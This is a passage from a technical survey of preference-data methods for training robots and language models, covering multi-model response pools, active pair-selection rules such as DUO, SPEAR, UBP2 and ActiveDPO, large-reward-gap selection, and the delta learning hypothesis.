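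Wang and colleagues got the safest models from data that a classifier could separate moderately well. Data that are harder to separate aren't necessarily better, since the two responses in a pair may be equally safe or the labels may be inconsistent.

They couldn't identify the features responsible. Attacks succeeded 51% of the time with the original data, in which humans chose the winners. The success rate was 49% after they equalised average length, 60% after they removed formatting marks and 53% after they matched the responses for relevance. The policy may have used a combination of smaller cues.

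Another problem with the three worst datasets is that nobody checked whether the designated winner was safer. It is fairer to compare the datasets that the reward model labelled, where the pools were 8 and 14 points worse than the policy's own responses. But the policy's own responses both come from a single source and resemble what the policy already does, and either difference could explain the gap. Single-source responses from another model would have separated these explanations, but the experiment didn't include any.

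The ranking also depends on the measure. Under a cruder measure based on standard refusal phrases, attacks succeeded 36% of the time after training on the pool of 11 models and 54% after training on the model's own responses. GPT-4o's judgement is probably more reliable, because a response can be harmless without containing a stock refusal. Still, the case against well-labelled pools is much weaker than the case against always preferring a stronger model.

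### What model pools add

The abstract of *More is Less* says that multi-model data improve general performance, but the results show little of this. On five tests of knowledge and common sense, each trained model's average scores were within about two percentage points of one another, whatever the data source. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence for pooling data from several models.

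They examined a popular shortcut, which is to generate every pair with the same two models and always prefer the larger one's response. Suppose a feature such as bullet points appears in a share p₁ of the larger model's responses and p₂ of the smaller one's. If the models write independently, anyone who looks only for that feature can guess the label with accuracy

1/2 + 1/2 × |p₁ − p₂|.

With shares of 80% and 20%, the accuracy is 80%, and collecting more pairs doesn't reduce it. When pairs from several policies are pooled, the formula uses the average of p₁ − p₂ over all pairs, so opposite differences can cancel out. If the winner's source uses more bullet points in half the pairs and fewer in the other half, by the same amount, bullet points don't predict the winner.

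Pooling data from several policies has to cancel the correlation between a stylistic feature and winning within each kind of prompt. If bullet points predict winning in maths and losing in coding, the two correlations can cancel overall, but the policy can still learn to use bullet points in maths and avoid them in coding. Pooling also can't remove a habit that good models tend to share, such as writing longer answers.

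Curci and colleagues measured how well style alone could identify winners on maths prompts. A classifier using only formatting scored a random winner above a random loser 83% of the time for one pair of OLMo 2 models and 100% of the time for another pair of models. Length also helped identify winners when Qwen3-4B was paired with Qwen3-0.6B, since the larger model's response was longer in 82% of pairs. In the pool labelled by an AI judge, the winner was longer in 55% of pairs.

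The team then trained small models on different versions of the same dataset and tested them on seven benchmarks. These are the average gains over four trained models:

| Source of the pairs | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|
| One fixed pair of models (average of five such pairs) | 0.42 |
| Nearly the same models, mixed together | 0.65 |
| Nine models, with winners from higher-scoring models | 1.01 |
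| The original pool, with labels from an AI judge | 2.54 |

The cleanest test of source variety, mixing nearly the same models, added only about a quarter of a point. The nine-model version gained more, but it also changed which models wrote the responses. The biggest improvement came with the judged pool, so checking individual responses may matter more than the number of sources. The nine-model gains were uneven. Instruction following improved by 6.6 points on average, while one model, Qwen1.5-4B, lost about 3 points on both school maths and coding.

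Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, isolated the effect of the labels from that of the responses. They generated one response from Gemma-2-9B and one from Mistral-7B for each prompt. A reward model preferred Gemma's response in about 70% of the pairs. Training a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with these labels raised its win rate on a chat benchmark from 14% to 20%. When they instead trained it on the same responses but always labelled Gemma's as better, its win rate fell to 10%. The difference was much smaller for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, which started at 13% and scored 14% with the reward model's labels and 13% when Gemma's response was always labelled as better.

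They also trained on pairs in which both responses came from the same model. For the 1-billion-parameter model, the win rate was 25% with Gemma's responses, 23% with its own and 19% with Mistral's. The larger model did best with its own, at 22%, against 16% and 15% with the others. Single-source data therefore did at least as well as the mixture in nearly every case, even when the source wasn't the model being trained. The comparison slightly favours single-source data, because those pairs used the best and worst of five responses, while the mixed pairs had only one response from each model.

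### Mixing across pairs

Preference data can draw on several models' skills without letting differences in style reveal the winner if both responses in each pair come from the same model. *FuseChat-3.0* (Yang, Wan and colleagues, 2025) built pairs this way from four large models. For chat prompts, it sampled five responses from each model, paired each model's best response with its worst, and kept the pairs whose winner had the highest reward-model score. For maths and coding, it paired correct answers with incorrect ones from the same model.

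Training Llama-3.1-8B to imitate the best responses in these data raised its average over 14 benchmarks from 40.5 to 43.2. DPO on pairs whose two responses came from the same source model then raised it to 47.3. Most of the improvement was in chat and instruction following, while coding declined slightly. The experiments didn't include training on pairs from different models for comparison, so it isn't clear how much using same-source pairs contributed.

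Pairing responses from the same model is still a sensible default, because it only requires sampling each model more than once. For safety training, the policy's own responses are the better starting point. A team that needs comparisons between models, for instance because only one of them writes a certain kind of answer, should label each pair by the quality of the responses, so that each model's responses are preferred in some pairs and rejected in others.

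## Choosing which pairs to label

Even a modest candidate pool contains far more pairs than a team can label. Two hundred humanoid segments make 19,900 pairs, and the budget may cover only 100 of them. The team can choose those 100 with the trace criterion described earlier, which requires only the trajectories' features. Most selection rules in robotics instead use the reward model trained on the labels so far to identify pairs whose labels would improve it.

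### The basic rules

*Uniform random sampling* takes almost no computation, but it mostly selects behaviors that are common in the pool. A random sample of 100 pairs from the earlier pool (60% falls, 25% shuffles, 14% jogs and 1% sprints) will include about 36 comparisons between two falls and 30 between a fall and a shuffle. The chance that at least one pair compares a sprint with a jog is only about one in four.

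*Ensemble disagreement* requires several reward models, usually three, trained from different starting weights or on different resamples of the labels. Each model predicts the probability that a labeler would prefer the first segment, and the rule picks the pairs for which these predictions have the highest variance.

*Entropy* needs only one prediction per pair, either from a single model or from the ensemble's average:

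H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

This is 1 bit when p is 0.5 and 0 when the prediction is certain, so the rule picks the closest calls. The two measures can disagree about which pairs are worth labelling:

| Pair | Three models' predictions | Variance | Entropy of the average | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running against falling | 0.98, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Two nearly identical strides | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
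| Standing still against a stumbling dash | 0.90, 0.50, 0.10 | 0.11 | 1.00 | 0.35 |

The last column is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the models' individual predictions. It estimates how much the label would reveal about which model is right. The first term alone gives the two strides the same score as the third pair, even though every model already predicts that the strides are equally good.

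Both rules can still fill a batch with redundant pairs. If the pool contains 50 pairs that each compare standing still with a stumbling dash, all 50 get a high score, and the rule may send them all to the labeller even though a few answers would show which behaviour the labeller prefers.

*Greedy k-centre* selection avoids near-duplicates and doesn't use the reward model. The usual version joins the states of both segments in a pair into one list of numbers and measures the distance between these lists. It repeatedly adds the pair whose nearest already-chosen pair is furthest away. The batch is varied, but the variety may be irrelevant, such as 50 different poses of a falling humanoid. Swapping the two segments in a pair can also change its list greatly, although the labeller would be making the same comparison.

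A *hybrid* rule selects pairs first for uncertainty and then for diversity. It might keep the 500 most uncertain pairs and then use k-centre to choose 100 of them. This removes duplicates only if the distance between states reliably shows which pairs are duplicates.

### Early results

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues labelled the pairs on which three reward models disagreed most, choosing from ten times as many candidates as they labelled. They compared this with choosing pairs at random, using 700 synthetic labels for each robotics task and 5,500 for each Atari game. In some tasks, choosing by disagreement produced a worse policy. They called the variance between the models' predictions a crude approximation and suggested that a better rule would estimate how much each label would help the policy. Some of these failures may have occurred because the labelled pairs showed behaviour the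 policy no longer produced, a problem QPA later addressed.

*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) compared the basic rules more systematically, using PEBBLE on a four-legged walking task with ten runs per rule. Disagreement and entropy both beat random selection. K-centre did no better than random and took longer to run. Adding k-centre to either uncertainty rule didn't improve its results.

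The success of entropy is surprising, because it tends to select pairs that are hard to tell apart. One version of the simulated labeller answered "equal" when two segments had similar rewards. Pairs chosen by the uncertainty rules got more of these answers than randomly chosen pairs, but the rules still produced better policies. An "equal" label is useful for training a reward model because it means the two segments should get the same score. But a person who can't see a difference may just pick one segment instead of answering "equal".

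Lee and colleagues also tested when to ask for labels. They fixed the total number of labels and compared equal batches throughout training with schedules that either doubled the first batch and shrank later ones, or halved the first batch and increased later ones. Neither alternative improved results much in most environments.

### DUO

A more recent robotics method combines three filters, one for relevance to the current policy, one for uncertainty and one for redundancy. Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DUO*, begin with a buffer of all the trajectories collected so far and score each one by how likely the current policy is to repeat its actions:

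O(τ) = Σ log π(a|s), summed over the steps of trajectory τ.

They then sample trajectories with probability

P(τ) ∝ max(0, (O(τ) − m) / d),

where m and d are the mean and standard deviation of O across the buffer. If four trajectories have scores of −40, −30, −20 and −10, the method never samples the first two, samples the third 25% of the time and the last 75% of the time. QPA simply takes the most recent trajectories, whereas this rule can also pick an old one that the current policy might still produce.

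Next, DUO cuts the sampled trajectories into segments and pairs them at random. It discards every pair for which all the reward models predict the same winner, and ranks the rest by

largest predicted probability − smallest predicted probability.

For standing still against the stumbling dash, the interval is 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80. The two identical strides score 0, so DUO avoids the main weakness of entropy. Using ordinary disagreement, measured by the standard deviation, instead of the interval would probably change little. With three models, the standard deviation is always between 0.41 and 0.47 times the interval, so the two measures rank most pairs in nearly the same order.

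The last filter removes redundant pairs. For each pair, DUO subtracts one segment's predicted reward from the other's at every step, which gives a list of differences. It groups these lists with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, and sends the labeller the pair closest to the centre of each cluster. It stops adding clusters when another would make little difference.

Suppose two pairs each compare a sprint with a fall, one onto the back and the other onto the face. The joint angles in the two falls are very different, but for three-step segments both pairs might give differences of (2, 2, 2), so they end up in the same cluster. A sprint compared with a run that stumbles at the last step might give (0, 0, 2), which belongs in another cluster. Feng and colleagues avoid clustering on states because many different-looking trajectories are about equally good, and a batch spread across states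 could consist of varied comparisons between bad trajectories. This may also explain why k-centre did so poorly in B-Pref.

DUO's weakness is that its clusters depend on a reward model that is still being trained. If the model scores only torso height, comparing an upright sprint with an upright jog gives differences near zero, as does comparing two identical strides, so DUO may treat the two comparisons as duplicates. Swapping the segments in a pair also reverses the sign of every difference, so the same contrast can end up in two clusters.

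Feng and colleagues compared DUO with PEBBLE, QPA and three other methods on seven simulated tasks, with synthetic labels and five runs per method:

| Task | Label budget | DUO's result |
|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking | 200 | Best |
| Cheetah, running | 200 | Slightly behind QPA |
| Four-legged robot, walking | 1,000 | Best, and close to training on the true reward |
| Robot arm, Sweep Into | 10,000 | Best |
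| Robot arm, Drawer Open | 4,000 | Best |
| Robot arm, Door Open | 4,000 or 5,000 | Same final success as the others |
| Robot arm, Window Open | 400 | Best |

On Door Open, DUO learned faster than the other methods and used only about 2,760 labels, while the others used nearly their full label budget. The paper gives two different figures for that budget. Removing any one of the three filters made the results worse.

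Part of DUO's advantage comes from timing. Because its last filter removes pairs, DUO uses fewer labels in each session and spreads its labelling budget over more of the training run. Spreading out the other methods' labelling in the same way improved all of them on the four-legged task, though DUO still did best. Timing had a larger effect here than in B-Pref, perhaps because B-Pref's schedules changed the initial batch sizes by only a factor of about two.

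The team also tried DUO with a human labeller, who answered 150 questions each for DUO and PEBBLE to train a four-legged robot to stand and wave its right hind leg. In ten trials after training, DUO's robot succeeded every time, while PEBBLE's could hardly stand. But there was only one participant, who already knew the task, and the ten trials tested the same training run. The comparison also omits QPA, so it can't separate the benefit of the redundancy filter from that of using relevant trajectories.

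### Pairs that are hard to judge

Most of these experiments used simulated labellers that always prefer the segment with the higher true reward, however small the difference. Human labels for close pairs are much noisier. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward gap of 0.1 gives the better segment only a 52.5% chance of being preferred. It would take about 1,600 labels on that pair to be reasonably sure which segment is better, compared with about 15 for a gap of 1.

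Pairs that split labellers evenly can be useful. If people are evenly split between an upright, slow run and a stooped, fast one, their answers show how much they value posture relative to speed. A 50–50 split between two nearly identical strides shows almost nothing, because there is no such trade-off. Entropy is equally high in both cases, which is a good reason not to use it alone with human labellers.

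Very different behaviours can be hard to compare too. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues, 2026) models answers as less reliable both when two items are nearly identical and when they are entirely dissimilar. The Bradley–Terry model accounts for only the first case, because it treats a comparison with a large reward gap as easy no matter how little the two items have in common. The paper's method can also construct an informative pair instead of searching a pool for one.

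People may also pay attention to only some of the differences between two trajectories. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) weights each feature in each question by how strongly it affects the answer. The robot then chooses the pair whose answer should reveal most about the reward. A wrong guess about what the person will notice could make the robot misread a clear answer.

### When an AI judge won't answer

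A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, can replace the human labeller in robotics. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SPEAR*, found that such judges often abstain when two images look alike. They tested five models on pairs of frames from a single demonstration of each task, where the frames were different distances apart:

| Frames apart | Judge abstained | Correct when it answered |
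|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 75.9% | 61.5% |
| 6–10 | 70.5% | 84.9% |
| 11–20 | 67.4% | 97.1% |
| 21–30 | 48.3% | 99.2% |
| 31 or more | 28.3% | 99.7% |

The figures for the larger distances cover fewer tasks, and frames from a successful demonstration are probably easier to judge than frames from a robot's early attempts. Even so, similar images clearly cause the judge to answer less often and to make more mistakes when it does answer.

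SPEAR trains a small network to predict whether the judge will answer. The network compares the two images' overall representations and also looks for local differences, such as whether a gripper is slightly open. It keeps learning from the judge's responses as training continues. SPEAR then scores each pair by

predicted chance of an answer × information gain.

A pair with an information gain of 0.35 and a 24% chance of an answer scores 0.08. A pair with a gain of 0.20 and a 72% chance scores 0.14, so SPEAR selects it for labeling instead. SPEAR also chooses each batch so that most high-scoring candidates are similar to at least one pair in it. The formula has no term for wrong answers, but avoiding similar images should also reduce them.

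SPEAR needed 960 queries to reach 30% success at opening a drawer, while an earlier method with random selection needed 1,640. The judge abstained on 30% of SPEAR's queries and 56% of the earlier method's, which left 676 usable labels for SPEAR and 729 for the earlier method. SPEAR therefore needed fewer queries almost entirely because the judge abstained less often, and its labels were only slightly more useful.

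A separate test compared selection rules on the same task:

| Selection rule | Final success |
|---|---|
| Random | 14% |
| Information gain alone | 21% |
| Chance of an answer alone | 70% |
| Both | 81% |

The 11-point difference between the last two rows is uncertain because the standard deviations were 24 and 13 points. The test also used a simulated judge, which abstained less and made fewer mistakes when the two segments differed more in true reward. Choosing pairs the judge could answer therefore also meant choosing pairs with larger reward gaps, and either could explain the improvement.

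Across six robot-arm tasks, the full system averaged 88.9% success, compared with 65.1% for the earlier method. Much of that gain may come from better exploration. SPEAR first trains the policy on a rough reward function written by the vision-language model, and later mixes in random actions. In a drawer-opening test, these changes raised final success from 25% to 88%. The system also learned three tasks on a real robot, using 500 to 720 comparisons for each.

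### Optimistic selection

Uncertainty rules can spend many labels on poor behaviour. *UBP2* tries to favour good behaviour instead. Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *UBP2*, train an ensemble of reward models and score each pair by

average predicted probability that the first segment wins + standard deviation of the predictions.

Nabail and colleagues rank candidates from across the whole buffer and label those with the highest scores. The average in their formula depends on the difference in reward between the segments, so a shuffle compared with a fall can score as highly as a sprint compared with a jog. This differs slightly from their description of the method as favouring high predicted reward and high uncertainty.

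The formula can also give a high score to a pair with little uncertainty. Of the three pairs in the first table, running against falling scores 0.99, standing against the stumbling dash scores about 0.83, and the two strides score 0.50. The rule would select running against falling for labeling, although all three models are already almost certain of the answer. In reverse order, the same pair would score about 0.02. UBP2 is therefore partly a rule for choosing large reward gaps. It also has no step that removes near-duplicates.

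The selection rule still worked well in the experiments. On ten simulated robot-arm tasks, with budgets of 500 to 10,000 synthetic labels, average success over training was 76.1% with the rule and 69.3% without it. Success was higher on every task, but more than a third of the total gain came from Sweep Into, where success was 36% with the rule and 11% without it. UBP2 also beat the disagreement and entropy rules on the harder tasks chosen for that comparison, and the entropy rule's success rate on Door Open was only 0.1%.

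These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the formula, since UBP2 also searches more of the buffer than the usual rules do. A useful test would rank the same candidates by disagreement alone.

### Selecting pairs for language models

For language models trained with DPO, Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *ActiveDPO*, measure uncertainty from the policy's implied reward instead of an ensemble. For each response they calculate the gradient of the implied reward, which lists how much the reward would change if each of the network's weights changed slightly. Subtracting the gradients of the two responses in a pair gives a vector φ, and the pair's score is

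√(φᵀ V⁻¹ φ), where V is the sum of φφᵀ over the pairs already chosen.

In the simplest case, where the policy's scores are linear in some features, φ is the feature difference g from the humanoid example and V is the design covariance matrix multiplied by the number of pairs. A pair's score is high when its two trajectories differ in a direction that the chosen pairs have barely covered.

For example, if V starts as the identity matrix, a pair with φ = (1, 0) scores 1. Another pair with the same φ scores 0.71 after the method has chosen one such pair, and 0.32 after it has chosen nine. A pair with φ = (0, 1) still scores 1. Updating V needs only the gradients, so the method can avoid repetition within a batch before anyone labels it. DUO needs a separate clustering step to do this. Unlike the trace criterion, ActiveDPO doesn't account for how much the policy's behaviour depends on each direction,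 so it may use labels on differences that hardly affect that behaviour.

The full gradient has one entry per model weight, so Lin and colleagues calculate it only for a small set of added weights and compress it to 8,192 numbers with a random projection. They also scale every gradient to the same magnitude, because magnitude varies with response length and would otherwise bias the selection. The theory behind the score covers wide, fully connected networks, and its extension to the transformers used in practice depends on a further argument.

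In each round, the current policy wrote three responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and each method chose 50 of the resulting 3,000 pairs to be labelled. Lin and colleagues trained three models with 2 to 7 billion parameters on summarisation and on writing long answers to questions. ActiveDPO generally achieved higher rewards than random selection and two earlier methods. In one case the other methods had caught up by the last round, and the team notes that the choice of method tends to matter less for larger models. A reward model both labelled the pairs and scored the results, so it isn't clear how much human judges would notice the improvement.

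In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned the same model on two different sets of examples, then trained both versions on each of three preference datasets. The dataset that worked best for one version worked worst for the other. A set of pairs carefully selected for one policy may therefore be less useful to a team training a different one.

Lee and colleagues (2026) are much less positive about selection in *Random Is Hard to Beat*. They trained four models with up to 7 billion parameters using on-policy DPO, and compared random pairs with one of the earlier methods from the ActiveDPO experiments. This method picks the prompts on which the policy's responses are least predictable, then the pairs with the largest difference in implied reward. It had no consistent advantage in win rate, even with strong AI judges, and each round of selection and training took about 20 times as long.

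The selection method sometimes prevented a collapse in general benchmark scores. When Gemma-2B trained on harmlessness with one of the judges, random selection lowered its average score by 9.6 points, while the selection method left it unchanged. The standard deviation for random selection was 15.9 points, so a few very bad runs probably caused most of the drop. The stronger models showed much smaller differences.

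Oh and colleagues suggest that random pairs from the current policy are already informative enough. Alternatively, the responses may have been too similar for any rule to find much better pairs. The result isn't evidence against ActiveDPO or DUO, because the method Oh and colleagues tested ends by choosing the pairs whose winner the policy already predicts most confidently. Lin and colleagues also found this method unreliable, and on one model it did worse than random selection.

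Choosing by uncertainty alone also has limits when the pool is more varied. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider et al., 2026) drew responses from 30 models and compared rules for choosing pairs. One rule picks the pair with the widest range of plausible win probabilities, much like DUO's interval. Rules that favoured large predicted differences in quality produced better policies and reward models than this one.

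Whether selection is worth the effort depends largely on what a label costs. If an AI judge can label a pair almost for free, a team can label more random pairs instead of calculating gradients for thousands of candidates. If experts need several minutes per pair, the calculation costs little by comparison, and a rule that removes duplicates is worth trying. The team should still label some random pairs and keep them out of training, because a reward model's accuracy on pairs chosen for being difficult or easy to judge is a poor estimate of its accuracy on the rest of the pool.

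## Choosing the pairs with the largest reward gap

A simpler selection rule ranks every pair in the pool by reward gap and takes those at the top. Labellers rarely make mistakes when one trajectory is good and the other is terrible, so the labels should be reliable. But the ranking requires an estimate of the rewards, which nearly always predicts the labels for the top pairs too. The rule is therefore more useful for deciding which comparisons a policy should train on than for learning what people prefer.

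### A humanoid and a robot arm

Ma, Stewart and Yim (2025) tested the rule in a Stanford course project on two simulated tasks. In Humanoid, a robot has to move forward without falling. In Pusher, a robot arm has to push an object to a target. They started with policies cloned from recorded behaviour and fine-tuned them on 1,000 preference pairs labelled by people and 4,500 with synthetic labels. Training on the full data improved performance by 16.6% in Humanoid and 4.5% in Pusher.

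They then cut the number of pairs to between 5 and 100 and compared random selection with choosing the pairs that had the largest reward gaps. They called the second method "importance sampling", a term that normally refers to a way of reweighting data. It did better than random selection in Pusher but worse in Humanoid, where all the largest-gap pairs compared a full run with an immediate fall.

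Humanoid's scoring makes this hard to avoid. In the standard version of the task, the robot earns 5 points for every step it stays up, and a run lasts 1,000 steps unless the robot falls. A full run earns 5,000 points for staying up, while a robot that falls after 20 steps earns about 100. Moving one metre per second faster for a whole run adds only about 1,250 points. Ranking pairs by the gap in total reward puts those that match a full run with an early fall at the top, and those that compare two ways of running much further down. Pusher runs normally all last the same number of steps, so survival can't dominate the ranking.

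Some of the humanoids that fell may have started so badly off balance that they would have fallen whatever they did. A label against such a run is weak evidence about its actions, but training would still make those actions less likely, even if they were the best available. DPO also requires both trajectories to start from the same context.

The evidence from this project is thin. The students reported the best epoch of each training run, which inflates noisy results. If ten epochs are equally good, the best of their ten scores will be about 1.5 standard deviations too high on average. They gave no statistics from repeated runs, and a result from five pairs can depend heavily on which five they are. They also used different sampling temperatures across tasks, 0.33σ and 1.25σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the policy's actions. More noise produces a more varied pool, so the results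 may differ because of the temperature rather than the task. Still, the Humanoid pairs are a real example of the homogeneous dataset described at the start, and the rule selected them from a pool that contained better pairs.

### What a lopsided comparison teaches

At a gap of 5, the better trajectory has a 99.3% chance of being preferred, so only about one label in 150 would favor the worse one. The label's variance, the factor p(1 − p) from earlier, is 0.0066.

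Variance isn't the only consideration, because a pair with no gap can't show how strongly people care about a difference. Suppose a team already knows which features matter and in what proportion, and only needs to learn the overall scale of the reward. The information each label provides about a proportional change in that scale is

gap² × p(1 − p).

The first factor grows with the gap and the second shrinks. Setting the derivative of their product to zero gives gap × tanh(gap/2) = 2, so the product is largest at a gap of about 2.4.

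| Reward gap | Chance that the better trajectory wins | Label variance | Information about scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.076 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.018 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.00005 | 0.005 |

With 100 labels, the standard error on the scale is about 15% at a gap of 2.4 and 25% at a gap of 5. At a gap of 10 it is about 150%, so the labels are almost useless. These gaps are in Bradley–Terry units, so a team would have to rescale a simulator's score before applying these figures to it.

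Large gaps are even less useful for learning how features trade off. Suppose people care equally about uprightness and speed, so the true weights are (1, 1), and a synthetic labeller always picks the trajectory with the higher reward. A run that beats a fall by one unit on each feature has a gap of 2, but, as before, its label only gives information about the sum of the two weights.

A pair that differs by (1, −0.8) has one trajectory that is more upright and another that is faster. The gap is only 0.2, but the label shows that uprightness counts for at least 0.8 times as much as speed. A pair that differs by (−0.8, 1) shows that speed counts for at least 0.8 times as much as uprightness. Together, the two labels restrict the ratio of the weights to between 0.8 and 1.25.

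This only works with a perfectly consistent labeller. A person whose choices follow the Bradley–Terry model would choose the better trajectory in either of those pairs only 55% of the time, so the team would need many labels to learn the same thing. Choosing pairs with large gaps is therefore easier to justify when labels are noisy than when a known reward function provides them.

### Large gaps for language models

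The ActiveUltraFeedback experiments by Melikidze and colleagues provide much stronger support for large gaps. Thirty models from 12 families, with between 0.5 and 671 billion parameters, each write a response to every prompt. An ensemble of twenty small networks that share a frozen language model then estimates each response's reward and the uncertainty of that estimate.

The system chooses one pair of responses for each prompt. An AI judge rates both from 1 to 5 on truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following, and the response with the higher average becomes the preferred one. The reward networks train on the new labels before the next batch of 64 prompts.

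Two of the selection rules look for large gaps while leaving room for uncertainty:

- **DRTS** draws a plausible reward for each response from its uncertainty range and takes the highest, then draws again and takes the lowest.
- **DeltaUCB** takes the pair with the largest gap between one response's most optimistic reward and the other's most pessimistic one.

For example, suppose response A has an estimated reward of 3 ± 1, B has 0 ± 1 and C has −0.5 ± 0.2. DeltaUCB pairs A with B, even though C has the lower estimate, because the gap between A and B could be as large as 5, compared with at most 4.7 for A and C.

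Melikidze and colleagues used each dataset of about 60,000 pairs to train an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model with DPO and, separately, a reward model. The policy gain in the table is the average improvement on four benchmarks covering school maths, instruction following, truthfulness and chat. The reward-model gain is the improvement on RewardBench 2, a test of how well a model picks the better response. Both gains are in percentage points.

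| Rule | Pair it aims for | Winner's average score | Loser's average score | Policy gain | Reward-model gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two responses | 4.52 | 3.56 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| UltraFeedback | Best of four against another of the four | 4.75 | 3.81 | 3.6 | 28.7 |
| MaxMin | Best of 30 against worst of 30 | 4.93 | 1.61 | 11.1 | 31.8 |
| DeltaQwen | A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model against a 0.6-billion one | 4.55 | 2.92 | 13.7 | 10.0 |
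| InfoMax | Most uncertain comparison | 3.67 | 3.16 | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| DTS | Two likely winners | 4.86 | 4.58 | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| MaxMinLCB | Strong response against its closest rival | 4.86 | 4.68 | 1.6 | 23.0 |
| DRTS | Likely best against likely worst | 4.75 | 1.97 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | Largest optimistic gap | 4.71 | 2.11 | 12.0 | 33.9 |

All four rules that produced wide gaps improved the policy by more than 11 points, and none of the other rules reached 5. Policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs from DRTS or DeltaUCB beat policies trained on all 60,000 randomly selected pairs. Both rules also beat random selection on three other collections of prompts when the policies were trained with DPO.

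A practical drawback of MaxMin is that the judge has to score all 30 responses to each prompt. DRTS and DeltaUCB need scores for only two, though all 30 models still have to write a response.

InfoMax, the uncertainty rule from the previous section, usually chose responses from small, older models. These models sometimes wrote good answers and sometimes failed, so their rewards were hard to predict. The large models were more consistent, so InfoMax chose their responses less often. DTS found excellent responses but paired them with others that were almost as good, which left only a small reward gap.

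Chat scores account for much of the large-gap rules' advantage. Without the chat benchmark, the average gains are 8.3 points for DRTS, 6.7 for DeltaUCB and 3.6 for random pairs. The selection settings for the active rules were also tuned on the benchmark scores, while random selection had none to tune. In five reruns, the average policy gain was 11.4 points for DRTS and 10.1 for DeltaUCB, both lower than in the table but still far above random selection.

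The benefit for reward models is much less certain. In the same reruns, the average gains were 27.7 points for DRTS and 28.2 for DeltaUCB, about the same as the 27.8 points from the single run with random pairs. On the Tülu 3 prompts, random pairs gained 36.0 points, between DRTS at 34.8 and DeltaUCB at 38.3.

Much of the policy advantage also disappears with other training algorithms:

| Algorithm | Gain with random pairs | Gain with DRTS | Gain with DeltaUCB |
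|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 4.6 | 12.7 | 12.0 |
| IPO, a variant of DPO with a different loss | 12.3 | 15.8 | 12.6 |
| SimPO | 16.6 | 18.1 | 17.5 |

When Melikidze and colleagues repeated training with different random seeds, the average gain had a standard deviation of 1.1 points for IPO and 1.5 for SimPO. Only the advantage of DRTS with IPO is clearly larger than this variation. Random pairs with SimPO also beat every selection rule with DPO, so changing the algorithm helped more than choosing better pairs. Random selection still needed far more pairs to reach these scores than selecting pairs with large gaps did.

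### Learning from two weak answers

DRTS and DeltaUCB build on *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025), which proposes that a model can learn from the difference between two responses even when neither is better than what it already writes. Imitating the better response would then make the model worse or at best leave it unchanged, but preference training on the pair can improve it beyond the level of either response.

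Their clearest experiment measured quality by the number of bold section headings. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct normally wrote 5.9 headings per response, and they trained it on responses with two or three.

| Training | Headings per response afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Imitate responses with three headings | 4.4 |
| Prefer three headings to two | 81.1 |
| Prefer two headings to three | 1.1 |
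| Prefer one response with three headings to another with three | 6.1 |

Imitation pulled the model down towards three headings, as expected. Preference training then pushed it towards more headings, until it turned nearly every word into one. This is good evidence for the hypothesis. It also shows the risk of a homogeneous dataset, since every pair rewarded one extra heading and none showed that 80 is too many.

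A more realistic test trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own responses to those of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Its average on eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. Training it to imitate its own responses lowered the average to 62.7, and reversing the preferences lowered it to 63.2. The improvement is small, but all the preferred responses came from the model itself.

Geng and colleagues then built a full training set by always preferring Qwen-2.5-3B's response to Qwen-2.5-1.5B's. Training on this set raised the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model's average on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. The original Tülu 3 preference data, which used much larger models and about $10,000 of GPT-4o labelling, raised it to 63.0. However, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model was stronger than the model being trained on at least one benchmark, scoring 63 to its 31 in competition maths. School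 maths is a better example of learning from weaker models. Preferring a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's responses to a 1-billion-parameter one's raised accuracy from 76.0% to 81.5%, even though the larger Llama scored only 75.7%.

Geng and colleagues tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models to see how large the gap between the two responses needs to be. Performance improved with the average gap until it reached about 0.55 on a five-point scale, then levelled off. The quality of the preferred response stopped mattering much once it matched that of the model being trained. Two pairings made the model worse. Both took the preferred response from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen, and the rejected response came from the 32-billion version in one and the 14-billion version in the other. Training made both responses in these pairs less likely, and Geng and colleagues suggest that this did harm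 because even the rejected responses were much better than the model's own.

Random pairs in ActiveUltraFeedback had an average gap of 0.96, which should already be past that plateau, yet wider gaps still helped a lot. The two studies used different judges, so their scales may not match. The 0.96 average can also include many near-ties, which are common among random pairs.

### Why a gap can be enough

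Geng and colleagues prove a version of the hypothesis for a simple yes-or-no classifier. Each classifier is a direction in space, and its accuracy depends on α, the cosine of the angle between its direction and the correct one. A student classifier learns to prefer a better teacher's answers to a worse teacher's. When the teachers agree, the pair has no effect. When they disagree, the student moves towards the better one. It can improve if

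(α_better − α_worse) × (1 − α_student²) > α_student × overlap,

where the overlap measures how far the difference between the teachers' errors points in the same direction as the student's own errors.

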